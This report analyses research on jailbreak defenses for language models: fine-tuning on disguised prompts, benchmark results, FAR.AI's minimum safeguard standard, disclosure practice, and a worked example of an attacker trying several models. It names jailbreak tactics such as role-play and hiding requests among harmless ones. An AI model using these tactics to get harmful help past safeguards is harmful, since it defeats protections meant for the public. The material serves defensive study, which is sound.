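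Training on the full collection made the model much safer with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The harmless examples also reduced the ASR from 36.7% to 14.0% on templates from another collection, possibly because the model could no longer succeed in training by refusing everything that looked like a jailbreak and had to rely more on the request itself.

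The second and third rows show how well a repair works on prompts unlike its training examples. Training on plain requests alone lowered the ASR for WildJailbreak attacks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. Training on disguised prompts alone lowered the ASR for plain requests much more, from 59.1% to 20.8%. The templates from another collection are a weaker test, since they probably use many of the same tactics as the training data. All these models started from Llama 2, so the experiment can't show whether the repair would work as well on another company's model.

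*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) builds each model's training data from that model's own failures. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.) The researchers made several jailbreak versions of each harmful request, for instance by adding role-play or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

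They tested the repaired models on jailbreaks from other collections and used two sets of harmless prompts to check for unnecessary refusals. Jailbreaks from other collections are a better test than the training prompts, but they can still share themes with the training data. Role-play, for example, was in the training data and is common in jailbreaks that people write.

A stricter test would leave one whole theme, such as all role-play prompts, out of training and measure how much the attack success rate for that theme still falls. Repeating the test on another company's model would show whether the fix generalizes equally well there. The researchers would also need to check that the model hadn't simply started refusing more requests of every kind.

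Developers also have to decide whether to aim a fix at a subject or a framing. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), plain requests about violent crimes got unsafe answers 1.56% of the time, compared with 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all subjects were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The most successful attacks used role-play, templates or structured formats. A fix aimed at these framings could help with many subjects, whereas extra training on plain requests about one subject might miss most of the failures.

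*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) looked inside three models of similar size and separated a signal for harm in general from the signals specific to each category of harm. The category signals could also trigger refusals, but how well they did so varied between models. A fix that strengthens a model's response to one category might therefore work better in some models than in others. The study didn't test any fixes, though, and it counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

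### A minimum standard for every developer

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, every developer's models should withstand attacks that other developers already block. Applying the standard doesn't require knowing why models fail. Timm and colleagues list 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A model that fails has weaker safeguards than competitors have already achieved, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

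Timm and colleagues recommend meeting the standard with several layers of protection, including filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and internal signals, and training the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that every weakness FAR.AI found already has a defense, and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

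That claim assumes that defenses used by Anthropic and OpenAI would also work for Google and xAI. This is plausible, especially for text filters, which can be put in front of any model. But the leaderboard compares finished products, so it doesn't show which layer stopped an attack or how well that layer would work with another developer's model. A good filter can also work regardless of why a model fails, so its success on other models wouldn't be evidence that they share a gap in training.

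Timm and colleagues have some evidence that companies could work on the same attacks. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across the five domains, although others helped only on particular models or domains. The random attacks and the expert's attacks also tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. Fixing the weaknesses that random testing finds should therefore also help against a skilled attacker, at least one who uses the same techniques.

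A shared list of attacks also encourages narrow fixes, because a developer could train its model to resist the 67 techniques and pass the test while similar attacks still work. Because companies patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they used. Companies can also fix weaknesses in one subject and neglect the rest. Grok's universal biology jailbreaks, for example, disappeared between versions 4.3 and 4.5.

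There are so many combinations that patching them one by one is impractical, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly. But new combinations of known techniques don't test whether a fix works against new techniques. A better safeguard would be to keep some techniques secret and compare each model's results on the public and secret ones. A model that did well only on the public techniques would probably have had a narrow fix. The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so passing it is weak evidence that a model would resist a persistent expert.

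Another limitation is that a standard based on what competitors already do will tend to rise only when one of them improves, even if models become dangerous faster than that. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.

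Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models makes this harder, because a report to one company leaves the other four exposed. Timm and colleagues sent their full report to the leading companies before publishing a version with some details removed.

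### When an attacker can try several models

An attacker who can use several models fails only if every one of them refuses. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 disguised requests and can put each one to three models. Models A and B each give harmful answers to 10% of the requests, and model C to 40%. If the models fail independently, the share of requests that all three refuse is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486.

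The attacker therefore gets a harmful answer to 514 of the 1,000 requests, more than any single model would give. The next table compares this with the results of several possible repairs. In the last column, the failures overlap as much as possible, so every request that breaks a safer model also breaks the less safe ones.

| Repair | Failure rates of A, B and C | Requests answered, independent failures | Requests answered, greatest possible overlap |
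|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 10%, 40% | 514 | 400 |
| A and B cut their failures by nine tenths | 1%, 1%, 40% | 412 | 400 |
| All three cut their failures by half | 5%, 5%, 20% | 278 | 200 |
| C matches the original A and B | 10%, 10%, 10% | 271 | 100 |

An excellent repair to A and B alone achieves little. With the greatest possible overlap in failures, it achieves nothing, because C still answers every request that the other two now refuse. A much weaker repair that works in all three models does far more good, so a fix that transfers is useful even if it is imperfect. A minimum standard that brings C up to the others' original level helps slightly more than the weaker repair when failures are independent. With the greatest possible overlap, it leaves the attacker with half as many answers as the weaker repair does (100 instead of 200).

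An attacker who can choose between models will get at least as many answers as the weakest one gives, however well the others are defended. Going by FAR.AI's leaderboard, further improvements to Claude Fable 5's defenses would do little to stop an attacker who can turn to Grok 4.5, except perhaps in biology, where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 either.

The example leaves out some advantages defenders have. Trying several models takes time and gives each company another chance to notice the attacker, and the weakest model may also give the least useful answers. Open models, however, favour the attacker, because people can run their own copies without the company's filters, and those copies stay in circulation after the developer releases a safer version.
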